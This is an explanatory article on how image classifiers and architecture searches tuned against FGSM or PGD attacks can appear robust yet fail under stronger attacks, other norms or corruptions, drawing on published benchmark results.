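# Overfitting of robustness to one attack family: why architectures tuned against FGSM or PGD can fail on other perturbations

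## Attacks, perturbation sets and architecture search

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Someone with access to the network can compute a change to the pixels, often too small for a person to see, that makes the network mislabel an image it had labeled correctly. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the procedure that finds it an attack. They measure a network's resistance by its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still labels correctly after a given attack of a given size.

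Designers also train a network's weights to raise robust accuracy, or run an automated search for the arrangement of layers that scores best. They usually measure robust accuracy with one of two closely related attacks, FGSM and PGD, because both need little compute. A network trained or chosen this way may overfit to that attack family, meaning that it holds up against the attack used but fails against other attacks, other kinds of change to the image, or ordinary damage such as blur.

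### Loss, gradient and budget

A network with K possible labels computes K scores for an image and predicts the label with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, L = −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives to the true label y. The loss is near zero when p(y) is close to 1 and becomes large as p(y) approaches 0.

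Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image, ∇ₓL. Each entry of this gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases.

An attacker who could replace the whole image would always succeed, so tests limit the size of the change. Three common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value; the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes (ordinary straight-line distance); and the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. The budget ε is the largest value allowed for the chosen norm.

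Images usually store each value as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, used that budget for most of their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. When they measured size by ℓ2, they used a budget of 0.5.

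An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allow quite different perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 limit but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They treated the loss as if it were a straight-line function of the pixels near the image. For such a function the most damaging change within an ℓ∞ budget is easy to find, since each value should move by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

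x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it moves a pixel with little influence on the loss as far as one with a large influence. Carlini and Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient before each:

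x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(x(t), y)) ]

Π is the projection. Under ℓ∞, it clips each value to within ε of the original image. The ℓ2 version steps along the gradient divided by its ℓ2 norm, and its projection scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε. PGD often starts from a random point within the budget.

FGSM and PGD can both be worked through by hand on a three-pixel image. Let the pixels have brightness levels 153, 51 and 102, or (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) on a 0-to-1 scale. The classifier computes a score s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1.1 and labels the image "cat" if s is positive and "dog" otherwise. The image shows a cat, and the classifier labels it correctly because s is 0.10. The loss rises as s falls, so the signs of its gradient with respect to the pixels are (−, +, −).

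With ε = 8/255, FGSM moves the pixels to 145, 59 and 94. The score s drops by 3.5 × 8/255, or about 0.11, to just below zero, so the classifier predicts "dog". One PGD step from the original image with α = 2/255 moves the pixels only to 151, 53 and 100, where s is still 0.07 and the prediction is correct. Three more steps bring them to 145, 59 and 94. A fifth would overshoot to 143, 61 and 92, and the projection would return them to 145, 59 and 94.

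Both attacks reach the same point because this classifier is linear, and FGSM is exact for linear models, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted. Real networks are nonlinear, so the loss might peak when the second pixel has risen by 3 levels and fall after that. FGSM would still raise the pixel by 8 levels, well past the peak, while PGD would move back and forth between 2 and 4.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested one CIFAR-10 network that was 87.3% accurate on unperturbed images. Within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

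### AutoAttack

PGD can also stall because of a badly chosen step size or the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, p(y) is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant produces this state without changing its predictions.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to need no tuning by the user. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

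- APGD on the cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress slows, and then resumes from the best point found so far.
- APGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, divides one gap between scores by another, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. It aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that produces an error, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget.
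- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, with 5,000 queries to the network per image.

AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds. Using different attacks can change the measured robustness considerably. One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests had 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the second. Another fell to 20.44% under Square Attack, the most damaging of the four for that network, and to 18.50% under all four together, because the other attacks succeeded on some images that Square Attack didn't break. For all but one of 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original publications, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13.

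AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and said they did not consider it the ultimate attack.

### An attack is separate from the set it searches

The budget and the norm define a perturbation set, which contains every change the attacker may make. An attack is one way of searching that set. Mądry and colleagues made this distinction explicit by first fixing a set S of allowed perturbations and then treating FGSM, PGD and other attacks as attempts to find the worst member of S.

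A successful attack proves that the perturbation set contains a harmful change, but a failed attack proves very little because, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out, a weak attack can miss a perturbation that exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. It also changes with the attack's settings, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) emphasises, so a percentage means little without the attack and budget used to measure it.

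Take a network tuned against PGD under ℓ∞ at 8/255. It can meet something new in three ways:

1. **A better search of the same set.** More steps, a different loss or a gradient-free method may find harmful changes that the tuning attack missed. The network was then never as robust as its score implied.
2. **A different set.** The attacker may work under ℓ2 or ℓ1, have a larger budget, or rotate the image. The old score may have been perfectly accurate for the old set, but the new one contains images that the old one excluded.
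3. **A corruption that nobody optimised.** Blur, noise and compression may change many pixels by much more than ε, but nobody picked those changes to cause an error. Accuracy on such images can be higher or lower than accuracy under attack.

A stronger attack improves the estimate of robustness only within the perturbation set it searches. Even a thorough AutoAttack evaluation under ℓ∞ at 8/255 does not show how the network handles an ℓ2 attack or a blurred photograph. Yet *Adversarial Frontiers* describes testing with a single budget and a selective choice of norms as still the common practice in 2026.

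### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss on unperturbed training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst allowed version of each image:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over images of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack to approximate it. At each training step, the attack perturbs the current batch of images, and the optimizer then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed batch.

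Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for adversarial training and weighted perturbed and unperturbed images equally. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD, with 7 steps of size 2/255 for CIFAR-10. Their method requires roughly eight gradient computations per weight update, seven for the attack and one for the update itself, while standard training requires one. This difference is a strong reason to prefer FGSM.

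Training on FGSM examples takes less computation than training on PGD examples, but when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget, the networks fitted the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM generates and showed no robustness to PGD. A sudden collapse of this sort partway through training is called catastrophic overfitting. With small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, and the problem did not arise.

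### Architecture search

Besides a network's weights, a designer chooses its architecture, meaning which layers it has and how they connect. Architecture search automates that choice by repeatedly proposing a candidate, scoring it, keeping it if it does well, and using the kept candidates to propose new ones.

In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) run the search as simulated evolution, with random mutations that add, remove or reconnect layers. Each candidate goes through standard training and is scored on a combination of its accuracy on unperturbed images and its accuracy under FGSM. They acknowledge that FGSM overstates the candidates' robustness, but use it because a stronger attack would push the accuracy of nearly every network without adversarial training close to zero, leaving the search no differences to select on.

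Early runs by Valentim and colleagues also showed how a search can exploit its score. The adversarial part of the score counted only images that a candidate had labelled correctly before the attack. Some candidates gave almost every image the same label. They labelled few images correctly, but attacks rarely changed those labels, so the candidates looked robust. The researchers had to add a rule that penalises such networks.

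A search also needs a search space, the full collection of architectures it may propose. Two of them recur in work on robustness.

NAS-Bench-201 (Dong and Yang, 2020) is a search space small enough to cover completely. Every network has the same skeleton, with three stages of five identical cells each, and only the cell design varies. A cell has four nodes joined by six edges, and each edge carries one of five operations: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, 3×3 average pooling, a skip connection that passes its input on unchanged, or "zero", which deletes the edge.

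That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Many are duplicates, because a skip connection can make one node a copy of another and a deleted edge can make different diagrams compute the same thing. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) counts 6,466 distinct networks. Dong and Yang trained every architecture for 200 epochs (passes through the data) on each of three datasets, using standard training, and published the results, so a search can look up a candidate's accuracy instead of training it. Jung and colleagues added each distinct network's accuracy under FGSM, PGD, APGD, Square Attack and a range of corruptions.

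The DARTS search space is far larger, with about 10¹⁸ possible architectures. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) defines cells with seven nodes (two inputs, four intermediate nodes and an output) and eight candidate operations per edge, including a "zero" operation that means no connection. The search designs two cells at once, a normal cell and a "reduction" cell that shrinks the image representation, and each has about 10⁹ possible forms.

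Nobody can train that many networks, so DARTS starts with a weighted mixture of all eight operations on every edge. It alternates between ordinary training of the network and gradient steps on the mixture weights that lower the loss on held-out validation images. This combines proposing and scoring architectures into one continuous process. Finally, DARTS keeps the two strongest incoming operations at each intermediate node, discards the trained weights and trains the resulting network from scratch.

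### What overfitting means here

Overfitting usually means that a model fits its training data better than new data, and this happens in adversarial training too. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD and tested it with the same attack, so only the images were new. The network's error on the test images fell to 43.2% and then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on the training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting, and stopping training early largely avoids it.

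The choice of an architecture can also overfit to images. When Liu and colleagues tuned DARTS's mixture weights on the same images as the network's ordinary weights, the best cell had a test error of 4.16%, worse than the 3.29% for random search. When they tuned the mixture weights on separate validation images, the error was 2.76%.

Overfitting to an attack is a different failure, and testing on held-out images does not detect it. It occurs when the choice of architecture or weights fits the attack used for scoring, so that the advantage seen under that attack shrinks or disappears under another test, which can use the same images. *Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations* (2023) makes the related criticism that earlier architecture searches for robust networks considered only adversarial attacks, although corruptions and other perturbations also matter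 in practice.

Showing that an architecture is overfitted to one attack requires comparing it, under a stronger attack, with the alternatives the designer rejected. A drop in its own accuracy is not enough evidence, since stronger attacks lower the accuracy of almost every network. Suppose network A keeps 60% accuracy under FGSM and network B keeps 55%, so a search picks A. If PGD reduces A to 30% and B to 25%, FGSM overstated the robustness of both, but the search still picked the better network. If PGD reduces A to 20% and B to 30%, the search picked the worse network under PGD because A's advantage was specific to FGSM.

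## What happens when an architecture is selected by its score on one attack

An architecture search repeatedly compares candidate networks and discards the losers. *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), a survey of the field, divides a search into the space of possible architectures, the strategy for moving through it, and the method of estimating how well a candidate performs. In a search for robust networks, the attack is part of the estimate. Each candidate first gets its weights, either from its own training or from a larger network that contains it. Its score is its accuracy under the attack, often combined with its accuracy on clean (unperturbed) images. Robustness affects the search only through this score, so a candidate with a weakness that the attack can't find loses no points for it and can still be selected.

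### Why the score comes from a cheap attack

Scoring all 6,466 distinct networks in NAS-Bench-201 on 10,000 test images takes about 65 million gradient computations with FGSM and 1.3 billion with 20-step PGD. Square Attack, at up to 5,000 queries per image, could need more than 300 billion passes through a network.

Training the candidates can take even more compute than attacking them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, trained every distinct NAS-Bench-201 network against 7-step PGD. One round on one dataset occupied 350 GPUs for about 34 hours, and all three datasets with three random seeds took about 107,000 GPU-hours. The DARTS space is far too large to train every network this way. Gambella and colleagues list the usual ways around full training: candidates share the weights of one large network, a statistical model predicts their accuracy, or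 the search relies on a quantity that requires no training. A fast attack is often one of several shortcuts, and each adds its own error to the score.

Saving compute is one reason to search with a weaker attack, but NERO-Net also found that without adversarial training, a strong attack can leave the candidate architectures with scores too similar to rank.

### How selection inflates the score

A little algebra shows what repeated selection does to an imperfect score. Write a candidate's score as

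s = r + e

where r is its true robust accuracy and e is the amount by which the attack overstates it. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so e is never negative. A candidate can reach the top through a large r or a large e, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Suppose r and e vary independently across candidates, with roughly bell-shaped distributions of equal spread. A candidate that scores 10 points above average then has, on average, 5 extra points of real robustness and 5 extra points of overstatement. More generally, the expected gain in r is this fraction of the lead in s:

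Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(e))

Under these assumptions, a longer search still finds more robust networks, but the winner's score overestimates its robustness by more than a typical candidate's score does.

The problem is worse if the same design features raise e and lower r. The fraction then becomes (Var(r) + Cov(r, e)) / Var(s), which is negative when the covariance is below −Var(r), so a longer search finds less robust networks. Sharp bends in the loss near an image could have this effect, because FGSM overshoots them and PGD doesn't.

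### RobNet, DSRNA and AdvRush

Three early projects chose quite different scores.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, scored architectures by their accuracy under PGD. They built a supernet, one large network containing all the candidates, and trained it against 7-step PGD, with a random sub-network switched on for each batch of images. They then sampled 1,000 sub-networks, trained each for three more epochs and attacked it with PGD. Accuracy under attack averaged 50.3%, and densely connected networks tended to do better.

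To search a larger space, in which every cell could have its own design, Guo and colleagues added a filter that took little compute. It compared how features changed across each cell for a clean image and for its attacked version, and rejected candidates in which the two changes differed greatly. The most robust of the resulting networks, which they called RobNets, was RobNet-free. After adversarial training, it had 52.57% accuracy under 100-step PGD at 8/255, against 47.46% for DenseNet-121, a standard hand-designed network.

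In *DSRNA*, Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2020) dropped the attack from the search and tried two other scores. One is a certified bound, a perturbation size below which no change can alter the prediction. They computed it by enclosing each layer's output between two linear functions and chaining these enclosures through the network. The bound covers every attack within the norm, which no attack-based score can do, but it is usually very conservative. The average ℓ∞ bound for their best CIFAR-10 network was 0.0049, or about 1.2 brightness levels, while their PGD tests allowed changes of up to 8 levels.

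Their other score uses the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each of the network's K output scores changes with each pixel value. For a small perturbation δ within an ℓ∞ budget ε, the change in output score k is approximately

|fₖ(x + δ) − fₖ(x)| ≈ |Jₖ · δ| ≤ ε · ‖Jₖ‖₁

where Jₖ is row k of the Jacobian and ‖Jₖ‖₁ is the sum of its absolute entries. The search favours architectures in which the right-hand side, averaged over labels and images, is small. It is also faster: 4 GPU-days for the certified bound on CIFAR-10, against 0.4 or 1.0 for the Jacobian (the paper gives both figures).

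Hosseini and colleagues reported higher accuracy than RobNet under every attack they tried, but the FGSM comparison is unsound. They ran FGSM at 2/255, while the FGSM figures they list for RobNet are identical to those Guo and colleagues measured at 8/255. Their PGD result is also doubtful. They report 97.42% clean accuracy and almost 60% under 100-step PGD at 8/255, but describe no adversarial training of the final network. Strong attacks normally reduce the accuracy of networks trained without it to almost zero.

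*AdvRush* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2021) scores architectures by the curvature of the loss with respect to the input pixels. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how sharply the loss bends in the worst direction. Computing it for every candidate would take too long, so AdvRush measures how much the loss gradient changes between an image and a point a fixed distance away, in the direction of the gradient's signs, which is also the direction FGSM uses. The search runs DARTS normally for 50 epochs, then adds the curvature penalty for ten more.

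The theorem that motivates the penalty relates the largest eigenvalue to the worst-case loss for different weights of a single architecture, assuming small perturbations and the same clean loss for all these weights. AdvRush uses the eigenvalue to compare different architectures, which the theorem doesn't quite cover.

The method worked fairly well in practice. After standard training, the AdvRush network had 55.91% accuracy under FGSM, the highest of seven architectures, although Mok and colleagues did not test networks trained that way against any other attack. After adversarial training, it also had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, at 50.05%.

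They also trained RobNet-free and DenseNet-121 with the same recipe. RobNet-free led by 1.2 points under 100-step PGD, compared with 5.1 in the original paper. Its lead under AutoAttack was 1.1 points. Most of the original advantage therefore disappeared when the training recipe changed, and hardly any of the remainder was specific to PGD.

Mok and colleagues also put attacks into the DARTS search, adjusting the architecture to lower the loss on FGSM or PGD examples. Both versions produced weaker networks than the curvature penalty. Using PGD instead of FGSM didn't help much. After adversarial training, the architectures found with FGSM were more accurate under 20-step PGD in two of three search schedules. A stronger attack doesn't guarantee a better architecture if the rest of the search works badly, and Mok and colleagues suspected that alternating between fitting clean and perturbed images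 had disrupted the search.

### A search whose alternatives are all known

The searches behind RobNet, DSRNA and AdvRush left millions of architectures unexamined, and nobody knows how those would have done. Jung and colleagues measured every architecture in NAS-Bench-201 after standard training, so anyone can compare the networks chosen by a search on FGSM accuracy with the best in the whole space, under each attack. Architecture made a large difference, with mean accuracy under attack ranging from 20% to 41% among networks with the same number of parameters.

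One strategy they ran was local search, which starts from a cell and evaluates its neighbours, the cells that differ from it in the operation on one edge. With six edges and four alternative operations for each, a cell has 24 neighbours. The search moves to the best neighbour and repeats until no neighbour scores higher. The score was FGSM accuracy at ε = 1/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most one brightness level.

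| Attack at ε = 1/255 | Accuracy of the networks chosen on FGSM | Best accuracy in the whole space | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.10% | 69.24% | 0.14 |
| PGD | 48.27% | 58.85% | 10.58 |
| APGD | 23.18% | 54.02% | 30.84 |
| Square Attack | 69.47% | 73.61% | 4.14 |

The search came within 0.14 points of the best FGSM accuracy that any network in the space can reach. But the networks it selected lost 21 points when PGD replaced FGSM and another 25 when APGD replaced PGD, even though all three attacks were allowed the same perturbations. So for at least 46% of the test images, FGSM missed a harmful change of at most one brightness level.

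The gaps are better evidence of a bad choice than these drops because they show that a better network was available. Some network in the search space was 10.58 points more accurate under PGD than the networks selected by FGSM accuracy, but the search either rejected it or never evaluated it.

Even so, the gaps make the choice look worse than it was. Each figure in the "best accuracy" column is the maximum for one attack, and the four maxima may belong to four different networks, so there may be no single network that reaches all four.

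The network with the highest APGD accuracy, 54.02%, may be too inaccurate on clean images to be useful. Its clean accuracy must be at least 54.02%, because a network's accuracy under attack can't exceed its clean accuracy. But a classifier with only 60% clean accuracy could reach that APGD score if its outputs barely respond to small changes in the input. Choosing another network could have gained at most 30.84 points under APGD, and a designer who also required good clean accuracy might have gained much less.

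The FGSM score carried over much better to Square Attack, which uses no gradients, than to PGD and APGD, which are close relatives of FGSM. At this tiny budget, the chosen networks were about as accurate under Square Attack as under FGSM. How thoroughly an attack searches the perturbation set seems to have mattered more here than whether it works like FGSM.

Jung and colleagues also ran the search on clean accuracy, ignoring attacks. Local search on FGSM accuracy did better than local search on clean accuracy under FGSM, PGD and APGD. The FGSM score was therefore informative about stronger attacks, and a designer who had only these two scores and was concerned about gradient attacks would have been right to use it. In the notation above, a higher s did bring some gain in r, though far less than the best networks in the space could offer. Searching on FGSM accuracy did not help on common corruptions,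 where mean accuracy was 56.57%, compared with 56.90% for the search on clean accuracy.

### How far the attacks agree on a ranking

A search depends more on how a score ranks the candidates than on the score's exact value. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. If four networks rank 1, 2, 3, 4 under one attack and 2, 1, 4, 3 under another, the correlation is 0.6.

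Wu and colleagues calculated it for Jung and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, with both attacks at 8/255:

| Pair of measurements | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy | 0.891 |
| FGSM accuracy and PGD accuracy | 0.487 |
| Clean accuracy and PGD accuracy | 0.322 |

Ranking these networks by FGSM accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by clean accuracy, but a rather different order from ranking them by PGD accuracy. At this budget, a search on FGSM would mostly find networks with high clean accuracy, which are often not the ones that resist PGD. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023), which uses the same dataset, also observes that a high-performing architecture isn't necessarily robust.

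However, the 0.487 correlation shouldn't be applied to the local search, which used a budget of 1/255. At 8/255, PGD leaves most networks with standard training so few correctly classified images that their ranking may depend on a handful of them, which would weaken the correlation with any other measurement. At 1/255, the chosen networks still had 48.27% accuracy under PGD, so differences between candidates were based on many more images. The weak agreement is also specific to standard training. When Wu and colleagues trained the same architectures against PGD, their rankings under the two attacks were almost identical.

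An overall correlation also includes thousands of poor networks that no search would select. Agreement among the top networks matters most to a designer, and there the order can reverse. *On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) compared five hand-designed networks with five from architecture searches, all without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, four of the five searched networks beat every hand-designed one under FGSM, but under 10-step PGD all five searched networks did worse than every hand-designed one.

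| Network | Origin | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-Net | Search | 66.08% | 11.10% |
| PC-DARTS | Search | 60.55% | 9.84% |
| DARTS | Search | 58.53% | 7.09% |
| DenseNet-169 | By hand | 53.53% | 26.21% |
| ResNet-18 | By hand | 52.43% | 24.27% |

Someone choosing among the ten architectures by FGSM accuracy would pick NSGA-Net. But DenseNet-169 is the most accurate of the ten under PGD, with more than twice NSGA-Net's accuracy.

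The searches that produced these networks didn't optimise FGSM accuracy, so the reversal only shows what could happen in a search that did. Differences in training recipe may also explain part of the pattern, because Devaguptapu and colleagues used published weights for some networks and trained others to match published accuracies. Their PGD figures for the hand-designed networks are surprisingly high for standard training at this budget, which suggests that the 10-step attack missed some adversarial examples. The NAS-Bench-201 comparison is less dramatic but more trustworthy, because only the cell design varies.

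### Why derivative scores fade as the budget grows

Jung and colleagues also used their dataset to check the kind of score that DSRNA and AdvRush rely on. They compared rankings by Jacobian and Hessian measurements with rankings by accuracy under attack. Both measurements correlated with accuracy under FGSM, and with accuracy under the other attacks when the budget was small. The correlation weakened at larger budgets.

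The Jacobian score ranks architectures in the same order at every budget ε, but their true ranking can change with the budget. The score is based on a bound equal to ε multiplied by a quantity that doesn't depend on ε, so doubling the budget doubles the bound for every architecture.

A Jacobian or Hessian describes a network at the original image and very near it. Further away, higher-order terms dominate. When the budget grows from 1/255 to 8/255, a term proportional to the perturbation, which the Jacobian captures, can grow 8-fold. A squared term, which the Hessian captures, can grow 64-fold, and a cubed term, which neither captures, can grow 512-fold.

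Take two networks that both label an image correctly, and let the margin be the lead of the correct label over its nearest rival. An attacker changes the image by t brightness levels along some direction, and the margins shrink as follows:

- network A: 10 − 2t
- network B: 10 − t − 0.1t³

At t = 0, B's margin is falling half as fast as A's, and both curves have a second derivative of zero. B therefore gets the better Jacobian score, and the two get the same Hessian score. The Jacobian ranking is correct at t = 1, where B's margin is 8.9 and A's is 8. At t = 4, A still has a margin of 2, while B's is −0.4 and B mislabels the image. Neither score could have revealed this, because the cubed term has no effect on the first or second derivative at the original image.

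The close match with FGSM has a similar explanation. FGSM computes only one gradient, at the original image. That gradient combines the Jacobian with the loss's sensitivity to each output score, so FGSM and the Jacobian score use the same local information. PGD computes later gradients at perturbed images, where the derivatives at the original image may no longer describe the loss.

Mok and colleagues adversarially trained AdvRush before it ranked first under AutoAttack at 8/255, whereas Jung and colleagues' networks had only standard training. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. Adversarial training tends to make the loss around each image smoother, so derivatives at the image describe a larger neighbourhood. A curvature score may therefore remain useful at perturbation sizes where it would fail for a network with standard training.

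## When the attack used for tuning is too weak

If the loss curves between an image and the edge of the perturbation budget, FGSM's single step can skip over a harmful perturbation and land on a harmless one. A network can then score well under FGSM and still fail on other perturbations within the same budget.

### How one large step can jump over an error

Suppose an attacker can change an image in only one way, by an amount δ between −1 and 1. Let the margin of the correct label be

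m(δ) = 1 − 5δ + 5δ²

The network answers correctly whenever the margin m is positive. At the original image (δ = 0), the margin is 1 and its slope is −5. A straight line with that slope reaches −4 at δ = 1, so FGSM moves there. But the true margin at δ = 1 is 1 − 5 + 5 = 1, the same as before the attack, so the network still answers correctly.

An attack with steps of 0.25 computes a new slope at each stop:

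| δ | Margin | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −5 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |

After two steps the margin is −0.25 and the network answers wrongly. The slope has reached zero, so the attack stays where it is.

Every δ between about 0.28 and 0.72 produces an error. Those values cover 22% of the allowed range, so an attacker who picked δ at random would succeed about once in five tries, whereas FGSM would fail every time.

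FGSM would also succeed if its budget were cut from 1 to 0.5, because it would then land at the bottom of the curve. A network can't be safer under the larger budget, which allows every perturbation the smaller one does, so FGSM's failure at 1 can't reflect real robustness.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when the gradients mislead an attack even though the perturbation set contains harmful changes. Its causes include a sharply bent loss, as in the example, and the extreme confidence that can stall PGD. Some networks include an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding each pixel to a few levels, which makes the output flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Others contain random components, so the attack follows a gradient that changes at every evaluation. Designers sometimes add such components as a defence, but masking can also arise unintentionally in ordinary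 training.

Several results should make a tester suspicious:

- FGSM fools the network more often than PGD with the same budget, although PGD has more chances to find an error.
- Accuracy under attack stays level or rises as the budget grows, or stays well above zero when the attacker may replace the whole image.
- Random sampling or a gradient-free method such as Square Attack finds errors that the gradient attacks missed.
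- Adversarial examples computed on a different network work better than those computed on the network itself.
- Accuracy on FGSM examples is higher than clean accuracy. An attacker can always leave an image alone, so a competent attack never makes a network more accurate.

One network in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack tests showed the third sign. A network that shows none of the five signs may still have unreliable gradients.

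### NERO-Net: an architecture evolved against FGSM

Valentim and colleagues started their evolutionary search from NSGA-Net, a small network from an earlier evolutionary search. They ran the search five times, for 100 generations of four new candidates each. Every candidate trained for at most 30 minutes, and the score weighted clean accuracy much more heavily than accuracy under FGSM at 8/255.

To see what the search had gained, they trained the winner and NSGA-Net from scratch with the same recipes, ten times each:

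| Training and test | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, clean | 95.55% | 93.47% |
| Standard training, FGSM | 39.73% | 47.88% |
| Standard training, 20-step PGD | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| Adversarial training, clean | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| Adversarial training, FGSM | 64.93% | 60.09% |
| Adversarial training, 20-step PGD | 50.75% | 44.69% |
| Adversarial training, AutoAttack | 47.13% | 40.40% |
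| Adversarial training, AutoAttack under ℓ2 | 60.79% | 70.98% |

The ℓ∞ tests used a budget of 8/255 and the ℓ2 test used 0.5. The accuracies under attack count only images the network labelled correctly beforehand. Over the whole test set, ℓ∞ AutoAttack accuracy was 33.96% for NERO-Net and about 40% for NSGA-Net.

With standard training, NERO-Net's lead of eight points under FGSM shrank to 0.13 points under PGD. Both networks were almost defenceless against PGD, and Valentim and colleagues say it would be misleading to call theirs robust. The result also supports their reason for searching with FGSM instead of PGD, because a search can hardly rank networks that score 0.00% and 0.13%. A smaller perturbation budget might have solved that problem, since PGD at 1/255 left clear differences between the NAS-Bench-201 networks.

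The weakness of FGSM doesn't explain why NERO-Net fell behind NSGA-Net after adversarial training, because NERO-Net trailed under FGSM too. The architecture lost its advantage when the training method changed. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the adversarially trained results. FAB and Square Attack, the last two attacks in AutoAttack, lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so Square Attack's gradient-free search found almost nothing that the gradient attacks had missed.

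Valentim and colleagues suspect that network size is the cause. NERO-Net has 26.72 million parameters and NSGA-Net has 3.37 million, so NERO-Net may need more data and may need to train for longer, and a training recipe common in architecture-search papers may suit NSGA-Net better. In preliminary experiments with standard training, changing only the learning strategy measurably changed accuracy under attack.

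This explanation is plausible but incomplete. After adversarial training, NERO-Net's clean accuracy was within a point of NSGA-Net's, which suggests that its training didn't stop far short of convergence. With the same trained weights, it also beat NSGA-Net by ten points under the ℓ2 version of AutoAttack, which consisted of only the two APGD attacks. A general shortage of training should have hurt it under both norms. Valentim and colleagues leave open whether the best architecture for standard training is also the best for adversarial training, but their result gives reason to doubt it.

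They also noticed that small mutations changed a candidate's FGSM accuracy much less predictably than its clean accuracy. Such a noisy score makes a candidate more likely to win by luck.

### Catastrophic overfitting, epoch by epoch

In NERO-Net's search, FGSM influenced only the choice of architecture. When FGSM also generates the training images, every weight update can exploit the attack's weaknesses, and the outcome can be much worse.

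Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual size. They used FGSM-RS, which starts from a random point near the image and then takes one FGSM step. For the first 12 epochs, the network slowly gained robustness. In the 13th it collapsed. The table compares the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD and the network at the end of training:

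| Test at 16/255 | Best checkpoint | Final network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 54.69% | 80.80% |
| FGSM | 34.31% | 76.62% |
| 10-step PGD | 26.01% | 0.00% |
| 50-step PGD | 17.85% | 0.00% |
| AutoAttack | 12.63% | 0.00% |

Clean accuracy rose by 26 points and FGSM accuracy by 42, so anyone who monitored only these two measures would have thought that training had suddenly succeeded. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the final network was more accurate on FGSM examples (47.41%) than on clean images (39.40%), but its accuracy under PGD was also 0.00%.

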